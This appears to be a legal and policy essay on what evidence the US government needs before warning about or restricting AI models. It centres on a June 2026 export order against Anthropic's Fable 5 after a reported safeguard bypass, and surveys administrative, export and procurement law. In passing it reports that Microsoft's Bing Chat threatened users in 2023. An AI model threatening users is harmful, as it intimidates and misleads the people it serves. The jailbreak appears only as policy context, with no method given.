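In June, Anthropic took only hours to make a rough comparison with other models. In its statement on the evening of the order, it said it had already confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the level of capability shown in the report it reviewed. The check was hurried and Anthropic had an interest in the result, but the government could have asked someone else to repeat it overnight.

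Waiting is much riskier when nobody can undo the harm. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, an order that arrives a day late may be useless because other people will have copies. Anthropic, by contrast, controlled access to Fable 5 and cut it off on the evening it received the letter. A delay could have allowed an attack in the meantime, but the government would still have been able to stop later ones.

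Official actions can also be hard to undo. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the June order showed other countries that the US government could cut off American models at any time without giving reasons, and so encouraged them to build their own. Lifting the order after 18 days would not fully restore their trust.

False alarms have a similar delayed cost. If officials warn whenever the probability reaches 1%, then 99 of every 100 warnings issued exactly at that bar will be false. Suppose each false one makes people less attentive, and this reduces the value of later warnings by 10 units. The warning is then worthwhile when

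200p > 2 + 10 × (1 − p),

which puts the bar at nearly 6% instead of 1%. Officials can reduce this cost by stating how likely they think the danger is. People have less reason to feel misled by a warning of a one-in-twenty chance when nothing happens.

The official weighing these harms may also have a stake in the result. An official who expects blame for an attack, but none for customers' lost work, might count only a tenth of the losses a restriction causes. The confidence needed to justify the restriction then falls from 17% to under 2%. An agency that relies on the model itself, or wants to keep a flaw for its own use, is tempted instead to stay silent.

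By June, the Trump administration and Anthropic were also in a political quarrel. R Street notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That history is a reason to want evidence that someone outside the quarrel could check, though it doesn't prove the order was retaliation. Outsiders' reactions can be partisan too. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) accused technology investors who had feared such controls under President Biden of cheering when Trump imposed them.

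Companies can also influence the estimate, because they supply much of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, describes "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A comment period at least lets others respond, but the June letter went out without one, and the known evidence came from companies and government agencies.

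### The debate over evidence in AI policy

Researchers and politicians argued about the right standard of evidence well before the June order. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, saying the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wrote that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of earlier computer systems. An article by 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, allowed for action under uncertainty but asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy".

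*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected these statements and warned that setting too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the firms that regulation would affect. Casper et al. complain that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies.

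A clean record can mislead people too. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39% (0.9 to the ninth power). Officials who wait for observed harm may therefore not act until after the first disaster.

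Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. The June order to withdraw a model from foreign users is substantive, so by their distinction thin evidence counts against it.

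The cost rule supports the distinction because a reporting duty imposes little burden and improves every later estimate, even though it may avert little harm by itself. Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden when they call the downside of registration negligible. Companies and officials may disagree about what a duty covers, and a reporting rule produces evidence only if companies know what they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

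*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, takes a similar view. It uses the term "evidence dilemma", borrowed from an international scientific assessment, for the problem that early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The report recommends that officials consider simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harms, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also recommends that officials generate more evidence by protecting outside testers and whistleblowers, collecting reports of harm, and requiring companies to publish safety information.

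The report's main examples of hidden evidence are tobacco and oil companies, which played down dangers that their own research had confirmed. The report says this comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives. The comparison also fits June 2026 poorly, because a company raised the alarm. Where companies may gain from exaggerating one another's faults, disclosure has to include the test conditions, or it may only spread the alarm faster.

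Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, so on this point they agree with Casado. They differ over what to do while the marginal risk is unknown. Casado would wait, whereas they would require disclosure and testing in the meantime. (Anthropic has since announced that one of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is joining the company.)

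Critics of the June order mostly feared that officials would restrict models whenever someone raised an alarm. R Street asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" for any laboratory whenever someone reported a vulnerability. Cato objected that officials had acted on "non-public reports" under rules that nobody could have known in advance. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. This is a good argument against restricting a model over one narrow jailbreak, since finding one does little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones if both have them. It doesn't show that officials should ignore jailbreaks that unlock more dangerous capabilities.

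Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained that in earlier AI debates some people "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quoted him approvingly while arguing against hurried AI regulation.

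Some people doubt that anyone can estimate the probability at all. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. The objection is much weaker for a jailbreak, because testers can repeat it and try the same task on other models, although the intentions of foreign spies remain a matter of judgement.

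### Emergency measures that lapse without better evidence

One way to reconcile the two sides is to let officials act briefly on weak evidence, but end the measure automatically unless they produce better evidence by fixed dates. The June order instead applied its licence requirement "until further notice", as quoted by News Times.

A time limit doesn't by itself justify a lower bar. Suppose a three-day hold costs a tenth as much as the full restriction and averts a tenth as much harm, so 10 and 60. The bar is still 17%. The advantage lies in what officials can learn during those days. If a test settles the question by the third day, a mistaken hold costs 10 instead of 100, while a correct one can continue and bring the full net benefit of 500. Compared with doing nothing, the hold is then worthwhile when

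500p > 10 × (1 − p),

or at about 2%.

But officials can usually run the test without the hold. The hold itself then averts only 60 units of harm over three days, at a cost of 10, so the bar goes back to 17%. A low bar makes sense if the test requires the hold, or if much of the harm would come early. If 300 of the 600 avertable units fell in the first three days, perhaps because a dangerous technique had just leaked, the bar would be about 3%. If instead the costs came early, because an abrupt shutdown broke customers' systems, even a short hold would need strong evidence.

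The later bars should concern the quality of the evidence more than the probability of harm. A law that demanded near-certainty after two weeks would end a restriction on a danger with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, even though the cost rule might well support keeping that restriction. A better law would require tests that make the probability estimate trustworthy, and then apply the cost rule to the result. The table shows how a hypothetical schedule of this kind might have worked in June.

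| Date | Evidence needed to start or continue | What officials are known to have had |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A written claim, a confirmed safeguard failure, and a reason to expect serious harm within days | Amazon's finding and, reportedly, the NSA's confirmation; no public evidence of imminent harm |
| 15 June | A comparison test by someone other than Amazon or Anthropic | No reported government comparison; Anthropic's own check pointed the other way |
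| 26 June | A second team's confirmation, and an estimate showing that the restriction averts more than it costs | Neither is public |

The hold on Fable 5 might not have begun. If the reports about the NSA are right, the bypass had been confirmed, but Amazon's method was not circulating publicly, so there was no obvious reason to expect a rush of attacks that weekend. Officials could have cited the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but that would have supported a hold on Mythos accounts and given little reason for one on Fable 5.

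If the hold had begun, the deadline on 15 June would have mattered most. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials that day, and most of the models needed for a comparison were on public sale. If an independent team had got the same results as Anthropic, Fable 5 could have returned about two weeks earlier than it did. The government would have had a far stronger case for keeping the model offline if the team had instead found that the technique gave access to abilities no other model offered.

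The real order ended largely through negotiation. When Lutnick partly relaxed it on 26 June, he cited "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor. The final letter, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, listed Anthropic's commitments, including working with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke them. He also cited an evaluation of diversion risks by BIS, the department's export-control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. However, Kessler later testified that another part of the department was responsible for the original analysis.

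Some of those commitments may be valuable. But a company whose main product is offline will agree to many demands, so its agreement is not evidence that the product was dangerous. If the order had been set to expire unless officials showed a continuing danger, they could not have kept Fable 5 offline just to obtain better terms.

Under such a scheme, officials could let an order lapse and issue a nearly identical one the next day, so renewal would have to depend on new evidence. A company could stall until the deadline, so the countdown should pause while it withholds access that the testers need. The conditions must also be fixed at the start. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends setting evidence standards before testing where feasible. That would have made it harder for officials in June to move from demanding one repair to demanding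 guardrails that nobody could bypass.

A low bar for emergencies could also discourage the reports that officials rely on. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents may hurt them in court. If a report of one narrow jailbreak can take a product off the market the next day, developers will have another reason not to look for jailbreaks or write them down. Requiring officials to run a comparison test before a hold, whenever a day's delay is safe, would weaken that reason.

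## What does the law ask of an agency that warns the public?

The cost rule sets a low bar for warnings because they usually impose little burden, but a warning can hurt the business it names as badly as a ban. In July 1971 a New York man died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of the 6,444 cans in that batch and soon extended it to everything the company made. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans turned out to be contaminated, all from the original batch. Gellhorn (1973) used the case in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* to show that a press release can ruin a company without the notice and hearing that normally precede an official penalty.

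The FDA based the wider recall on its inspectors' findings of a faulty can sealer, a machine that undercooked the food, and records too poor to show which cans were affected. It had less evidence that October, when it warned about Stokely-Van Camp's green beans because a boy had tested positive for botulism. Antibiotics he had taken for a cold had caused a false positive. The FDA withdrew the warning three days later, and the company estimated its losses in the millions. The FDA's commissioner replied that the public interest sometimes "demands action before the scientific case is complete".

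### Why courts seldom review a warning

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, generally lets people challenge only "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an act is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, such as creating a duty or removing a right. Unlike a restriction, a warning normally doesn't meet that test, even if it greatly reduces sales.

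The leading case is about respirators for asbestos. Federal rules approved 13 types, but in 1986 two agencies published a guide that recommended only two and labeled the other 11 "not recommended". Manufacturers sued, arguing that the agencies had in effect withdrawn their approval without following the procedure for changing a rule. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them in *Industrial Safety Equipment Association, Inc., et al., Appellants v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1988). Chief Judge Wald reasoned that all 13 types remained lawful and that any lost sales would come from customers' own choices. She also rejected the manufacturers' constitutional claim because their certificates were still valid.

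A court is more likely to review an agency's opinion when the agency attaches a legal threat to it. In a later pesticide case, the D.C. Circuit (2010) agreed to review the Environmental Protection Agency's position that it could treat a company's registered products as misbranded if the company did not comply with a new agency decision. By the same logic, a court would probably not review a statement that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, "does not recommend" a model, but it might well review a statement that selling the model would break the law.

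Wald left open the possibility that an agency imposes a "sanction" that courts can review when it sets out to punish a company through publicity, especially false or unauthorised publicity. The respirator makers had shown neither falsity nor an intent to punish. Other plaintiffs have found it hard to win review on this basis. According to a table of cases published by ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure, a man named Barry said that a Securities and Exchange Commission press release had falsely accused his mail-order business of selling pornography. He wanted the court to order a retraction that would reach the same audience, but the court held that the press release was neither "agency action" nor "final".

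In the AI disputes, the statement most likely to fit Wald's exception came in June, when the administration publicly blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls. Anthropic would have had to show that the accusation was false or that officials made it to punish the company. The officials could have answered that they were explaining a decision they had already made.

Gellhorn also gives practical reasons for the courts' reluctance. A judge usually has no record to review and no clear standard to apply, and by the time the case is heard the damage is done. Secret evidence makes the lack of a record worse. He concludes that most of the control has to come from inside the agency, before it publishes anything.

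### Standards for an agency's own use

According to Gellhorn, an agency should first ask whether Congress has authorised it to issue the publicity. If so, it should consider how badly the public needs the information, whether a less harmful step would work, how accurate and effective the announcement is likely to be, and how much undeserved harm it could do. His article grew out of a report for ACUS, which turned much of it into Recommendation 73-1 the same year. ACUS asked agencies to keep their publicity factual, avoid disparaging language, and give the subject of a pending proceeding advance notice where practicable. If a statement turns out to be wrong and the person it names asks for a correction, the agency should issue one in the same way as the original. ACUS cannot enforce these recommendations.

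ACUS also asked agencies to disclose prominently when a statement has a "limited basis". This matters for secret evidence because the public may overestimate it, as Gellhorn's account of the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking shows. The committee behind the report met in an underground room and locked its records in vaults. Officials released the report on a Saturday, apparently to get it into the Sunday papers, and kept reporters in the room for a news conference. Many people thought the committee had discovered new proof, but it had only evaluated earlier studies, as the report itself acknowledged.

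Secrecy had made the evidence look stronger than it was, though the misunderstanding probably did more good than harm because the committee was right about smoking. Classified tests can also make a warning look better supported than it is, since readers may assume that the evidence they aren't allowed to see is conclusive.

### The consumer-product rule

Congress has imposed much stricter duties on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with goods such as toys and appliances. They are in section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*. Before the Commission publishes information from which people could readily identify a product's maker, it must normally:

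1. send the company a summary at least 15 days ahead, where practicable;
2. give it a reasonable chance to comment, and publish the comments if it asks;
3. take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair, and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act;
4. give at least five days' notice before releasing a document that the company still says is inaccurate.

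During those five days the company can ask a federal court to stop the release, and the court may do so if the Commission has not taken the reasonable steps. A judge can therefore review specific steps before the damage occurs. If the Commission finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading about a product's safety, it must publish a retraction in an equivalent manner. The rules also cover any employee speaking in an official capacity, so the Commission can't avoid them by having an employee brief a reporter.

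The main criticism of the notice requirement is that it delays warnings. If a product injures four people a week and a warning would prevent half of those injuries, a 15-day wait results in about four preventable injuries. Critics often cite Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. In April 2019 the Commission and the company warned of ten deaths. *Consumer Reports* then linked the product to at least 32 deaths, using data that the Commission had released by mistake, and Fisher-Price recalled it within days.

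In an emergency, the Commission can shorten the notice period if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. Congress also cut the ordinary period from 30 days to 15 in 2008. The exception answers much of the criticism in principle, but a cautious agency may still prefer negotiating over wording to risking a lawsuit. The law gives further protection to the reports companies must file about their own hazardous products. The Commission generally can't release them without the company's consent, a formal complaint, a settlement or an emergency finding. That may encourage companies to be candid, but it also keeps some of the best evidence from the public.

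No rule as strict as section 6(b) applies to AI warnings from the Commerce Department or the NSA. If one had, and officials had wanted on 12 June to warn about Fable 5 instead of restricting it, the ordinary notice period would have run until 27 June. With an emergency finding, they could have published much sooner, after giving Anthropic perhaps a day to reply, which was enough time for its rough comparison test.

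### The Information Quality Act

A broader set of rules covers scientific claims by most federal agencies. In the Information Quality Act, a short provision of a spending law, Congress told the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write standards for the information that agencies publish. The strictest parts of OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) apply to "influential" scientific, financial or statistical information, meaning information with a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. For such information, an agency must generally be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis and get a similar result. The agency doesn't have to redo the analysis itself before publishing.

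When data must stay confidential, OMB says the agency must apply "especially rigorous robustness checks" and document them. A robustness check tests whether a result holds after a reasonable change in method. For a jailbreak, testers might reword the prompts, have someone else score the answers, and repeat the test on a fresh copy of the model. OMB also suggested letting a qualified party redo the analysis under the same confidentiality rules as the original analysts. It cited the reanalysis of two major studies linking air pollution to deaths as an example.

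Even when the data are secret, OMB's guidelines require agencies to disclose their specific sources, quantitative methods and assumptions "in all cases". An agency that publishes an outsider's information in a way that suggests it agrees is also responsible for the quality of that information. If Commerce published a company's test results as grounds for concern, the guidelines would apply even though the company had done the testing.

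Enforcement is weak. Someone who thinks a statement is wrong can ask the agency to correct it, then appeal within the same agency. Agencies must also report to OMB every year (OMB, 2019). In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), trade groups challenged official statements about salt and blood pressure, and a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

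The exceptions are also broad. OMB's guidelines don't apply to press releases, and many warnings reach the public that way. ACUS found that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, exempt press releases broadly in their own guidelines. In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), another appeals court accepted this exemption when a former drug-company executive tried to correct a press release about his conviction. Agencies may also waive the standards temporarily in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to homeland security.

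President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) directs officials to communicate uncertainty and publish the data behind influential findings. But it applies to national security matters only if the head of the agency decides, in his or her "sole and exclusive discretion", that it should, so the officials most likely to rely on secret evidence can choose whether to follow it. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

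The Department of War, the NSA's parent department, has a procedure for correction requests and appeals, and says its published information goes through internal peer review. The U.S. House has passed a bill, H.R. 6329, that would require agencies to update their guidelines and use the "best reasonably available" evidence for influential information about their rules and guidance. A better standard would help most if someone outside the agency could enforce it.

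### German and European tests

German courts have been more willing to examine the warning itself. In 1985 the federal health ministry published a list of wines in which laboratories had found diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and named the bottlers. Some bottlers argued that the list violated their constitutional freedom to carry on a trade. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in its *Glykol* decision of June 2002. It held that this freedom doesn't shield a business from official information that influences the market, as long as the government stays within its powers and the information is accurate and presented in a factual and restrained way.

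The court held that officials may publish before they have settled the facts if the public interest justifies it and they have checked as carefully as the circumstances allow. They should tell the public about any remaining uncertainty. If the information proves wrong, they must not keep spreading it or leave it uncorrected while it still matters to buyers.

The bottlers lost, like the respirator makers, but only after the judges had examined how the government had behaved. The court held that a proper warning did not interfere with the bottlers' rights. Critics object that this let the government publish damaging information without specific permission from parliament. In 2018 the court was stricter about a law that required authorities to name businesses that had broken food rules. It held that such targeted publicity can amount to an interference, and that the law had to limit how long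 the information stayed public.

EU food law goes further by requiring some warnings. Article 10 of Regulation 178/2002 applies when authorities have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a food may endanger health. Depending on how serious the risk is, they must take appropriate steps to tell the public what the risk is, which food is involved "to the fullest extent possible", and what they are doing about it. Because the law requires only reasonable suspicion, a warning that later proves mistaken may still have been lawful. Under the EU AI Act, a panel of scientists sends alerts about the most powerful models to regulators, not to the public.

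The Karl Berger case concerned whether authorities could name a company when nobody's health was at risk. In 2006 Bavarian officials named a game-meat business after inspections found meat that smelled rancid and in some cases had begun to rot. The meat was unfit to eat, but officials had not shown that it was dangerous. The owner sought damages, arguing that Article 10 allowed such publicity only where there was a health risk. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 10 did not prevent national law from also allowing it for food that was unfit to eat but not a health risk, although authorities still had to respect professional secrecy.

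### Testing the December encryption warning

None of these foreign or consumer-product rules governed the December 2026 encryption warning. Applied by analogy, they give a mixed result.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to warn (Gellhorn, *Glykol*) | Probably met | Protecting government networks is part of the agencies' job |
| Factual and restrained language (ACUS, *Glykol*) | Mostly met | The joint statement denied an "immediate and widespread threat" |
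| Openness about limits and uncertainty (ACUS, *Glykol*) | Partly met | It credited AI companies with the discoveries, but readers could not judge the strength of the evidence |
| Identifying the hazard as fully as possible (Article 10) | Disputed | It named no algorithm |
| Published methods and documented checks (OMB) | Not met in public | It gave no technical details |
| Notice to the maker and a chance to comment (section 6(b)) | Does not fit | It named no product or maker |
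| Retraction at a named person's request (ACUS) | Does not fit | It accused nobody |

The result under Article 10 depends on what "possible" means. Naming a weak algorithm could help an attacker, whereas naming a contaminated soup doesn't make the contamination worse. Officials could therefore defend leaving out the algorithm's name. They would have more trouble defending their failure to make clear that the new post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses.

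OMB's exclusion for press releases probably covers the NSA's joint statement with ONCD and CISA. The NSA's technical advisory is a harder case, because it was a separate document with detailed recommendations. If OMB's guidelines do apply to the advisory, the NSA would struggle to publish its methods, because describing them would reveal the attack. The agency might claim the waiver for imminent threats, but it played down the immediate danger in the joint statement. The best argument for a waiver is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

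OMB's alternative of a confidential reanalysis suits this case much better. British officials confirmed the discovery without publishing it, which provides some of the assurance that a reanalysis would, but they did not say how they had checked it. It would have helped readers to know how many teams had verified the result, whether they had worked independently, and whether they had run the attack or only checked the mathematics. None of these facts would normally reveal which algorithm was weak.

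The notice rules fail for a different reason. Nobody manufactures elliptic-curve cryptography the way Bon Vivant made soup, so there was no single company to notify. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had made the discoveries, discussed with the government what to release. The people who stood to lose, such as bitcoin holders and businesses facing hurried upgrades, had no such chance. They would also find it very hard to sue, because their losses, like the respirator makers', came through other people's reactions to the news.

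One part of section 6(b) would still fit AI warnings. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission itself releases safety information about a whole class of products, it must have procedures to make sure that the information is accurate and not misleading, even if no maker is identifiable. A similar duty for AI warnings would require officials to have someone outside the team that made the finding check both the evidence and the wording before release.

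## What grounds does the law require for restricting an AI system?

Congress exempted most decisions under US export law, which the Commerce Department used for the June order, from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review. Courts may therefore hardly examine such a restriction, although one would expect them to examine it more closely than a warning because it changes what people may lawfully do.

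Governments can also restrict a model by no longer buying it and stopping contractors from supplying it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's Claude in March 2026. A market regulator can make the developer change or withdraw a model, a power the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission. Each law requires officials to show something different.

| Law | What officials must find | Evidence they need | Who decides | Who can check |
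|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules (15 C.F.R. 744.22) | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get or use the item | No stated minimum | Commerce Department | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system | A risk assessment, and a written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available | Secretary of War | Federal district courts and Congress |
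| US supply chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) | A risk that any person will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | Substantial support in the record or in classified evidence | Head of the agency | The D.C. Circuit and Congress |
| EU AI Act (Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | For orders to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern | European Commission | EU courts |

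### The grounds for an "is informed" letter

Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic four days after the company received it, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order's legal basis. Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation on military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. The regulation requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item is going to a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. For cases in which the exporter may not know, paragraph (b) allows Commerce to inform a company individually that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that such a user will get or use the item.

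The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable", set a standard of proof or require officials to show the company their evidence. Officials may give the notice orally if they follow it with a written one within two working days.

The government must find a risk that a particular kind of user will obtain the item, so proof that Amazon's technique worked would not have been enough. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would make possible.

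The letter was also far broader than usual. Just Security reports that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with specific customers in China. It called the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order still did not cover lawful permanent residents of the United States, whom the export rules don't count as foreign.

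A regulation about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian hospital's access. The government could reply that an online customer in Canada might be a front for someone in China, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check. This argument is reasonable for a broad order on Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. It is much weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen its users, and weaker still for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

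The statute that Lutnick cited, 50 U.S.C. 4817, lets Commerce impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. But the government must first identify those technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. In that process, officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether the controls would keep the technology from spreading abroad.

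A comparison test and the cost rule are meant to answer similar questions. But Kessler told Congress that the order skipped interagency review. Commerce might argue that officials had already identified the relevant technology in an earlier process. Even so, no public account shows that anyone considered foreign rivals such as Kimi K2.7 before Lutnick sent the letter.

### Is using a model over the internet an "export"?

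Commerce can require an export licence only for something that counts as an export. To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the order depended on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, answering a customer's prompt probably does not release a model. The customer sends a question and receives text, but never sees the model's code, design or weights. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. If using Fable 5 is similar, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using it.

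The essay accepts that the weights are different, because anyone who has them and the model's design has the working model. So the order may have had a stronger legal basis for foreign Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights than for ordinary customers.

Commerce would probably answer that customers can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities this way. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Giving a foreign national in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard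 to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more than the possibility of reverse-engineering.

Distillation also fits poorly with the danger Lutnick described, because an intelligence officer who obtains one working piece of attack code has not copied a model. If Commerce feared copying, it could have targeted customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that fits Lutnick's fear better. An individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something the export rules already cover. The customer receives the answer, so there would be no doubt about its release. But the letter restricted the models, and it named no controlled item that their answers could help someone develop. To use this theory, Commerce would need evidence of what Fable 5 tells people, which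 is what Anthropic and the officials disagreed about in June.

Other legal bases have problems too. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the government's list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but the law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Anthropic might also have argued that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software. The essay calls this argument plausible, but it seems doubtful for Fable 5 because the public could use the model without receiving a copy.

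### The exemption from ordinary court review

With two exceptions, 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the functions that officials exercise under the export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review. The President must explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two congressional committees in advance. A letter that applies an existing regulation to one company is presumably not such a change, so it would not require advance notice to the committees.

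The leading decision on the exemption is the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), which concerned computer files for 3D-printed guns. In January 2020, a State Department rule transferred control of the files to the Commerce Department, which has looser export rules. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued. A trial judge blocked the State Department's rule, partly because Commerce had added a provision about the files to its own final rule without first letting the public comment on it.

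The appeals court reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Judge Ryan Nelson reasoned that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which the Administrative Procedure Act gives for most suits against agencies. When Congress exempted export functions from that Act, it also withdrew this consent, making those functions "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Judge Robert Whaley dissented because he thought the new arrangement would escape proper oversight. But he argued that the Commerce exemption was irrelevant because the trial judge had blocked only the State Department's rule, so his dissent offers little help to someone challenging a Commerce letter.

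If other courts agree with Nelson, judges ordinarily won't review whether substantial evidence supported Lutnick's finding of an unacceptable risk, so officials will decide for themselves how much proof is enough.

The decision binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, but not those in Washington, D.C. The states had sued only under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger can still try to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit held that a bar on judicial review in an earlier export law did not stop it from deciding whether the Commerce Secretary had exceeded his powers.

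A court might decide whether using Fable 5 counts as an export, since that concerns Commerce's powers, but it would probably refuse to consider the evidence on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Anthropic could therefore have had the order struck down without anyone examining the tests behind it, or lost even though its comparison tests were right.

On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington. It argues that Commerce can't treat access to a model over the internet as a release, and also raises the argument about informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the last controls a week later. The government could now ask the court to dismiss the case because there is no order left to cancel. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, and courts don't always let the government avoid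 a ruling by stopping something it could easily resume. The case may therefore end without the court deciding what an export is.

### The San Francisco ruling on "supply chain risk"

Courts have looked much more closely at the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which concerns a supplier's conduct and contract terms more than what its model can do. In late 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the ones on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in.

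Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress passed that law in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Secretary must also conclude in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

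The government's evidence was thin. Its whole explanation was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers tested every new version before use.

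Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left only the department's distrust of the company as a reason. Lin's reasoning resembles a comparison test, because a danger that every supplier poses can't explain why officials singled out Anthropic.

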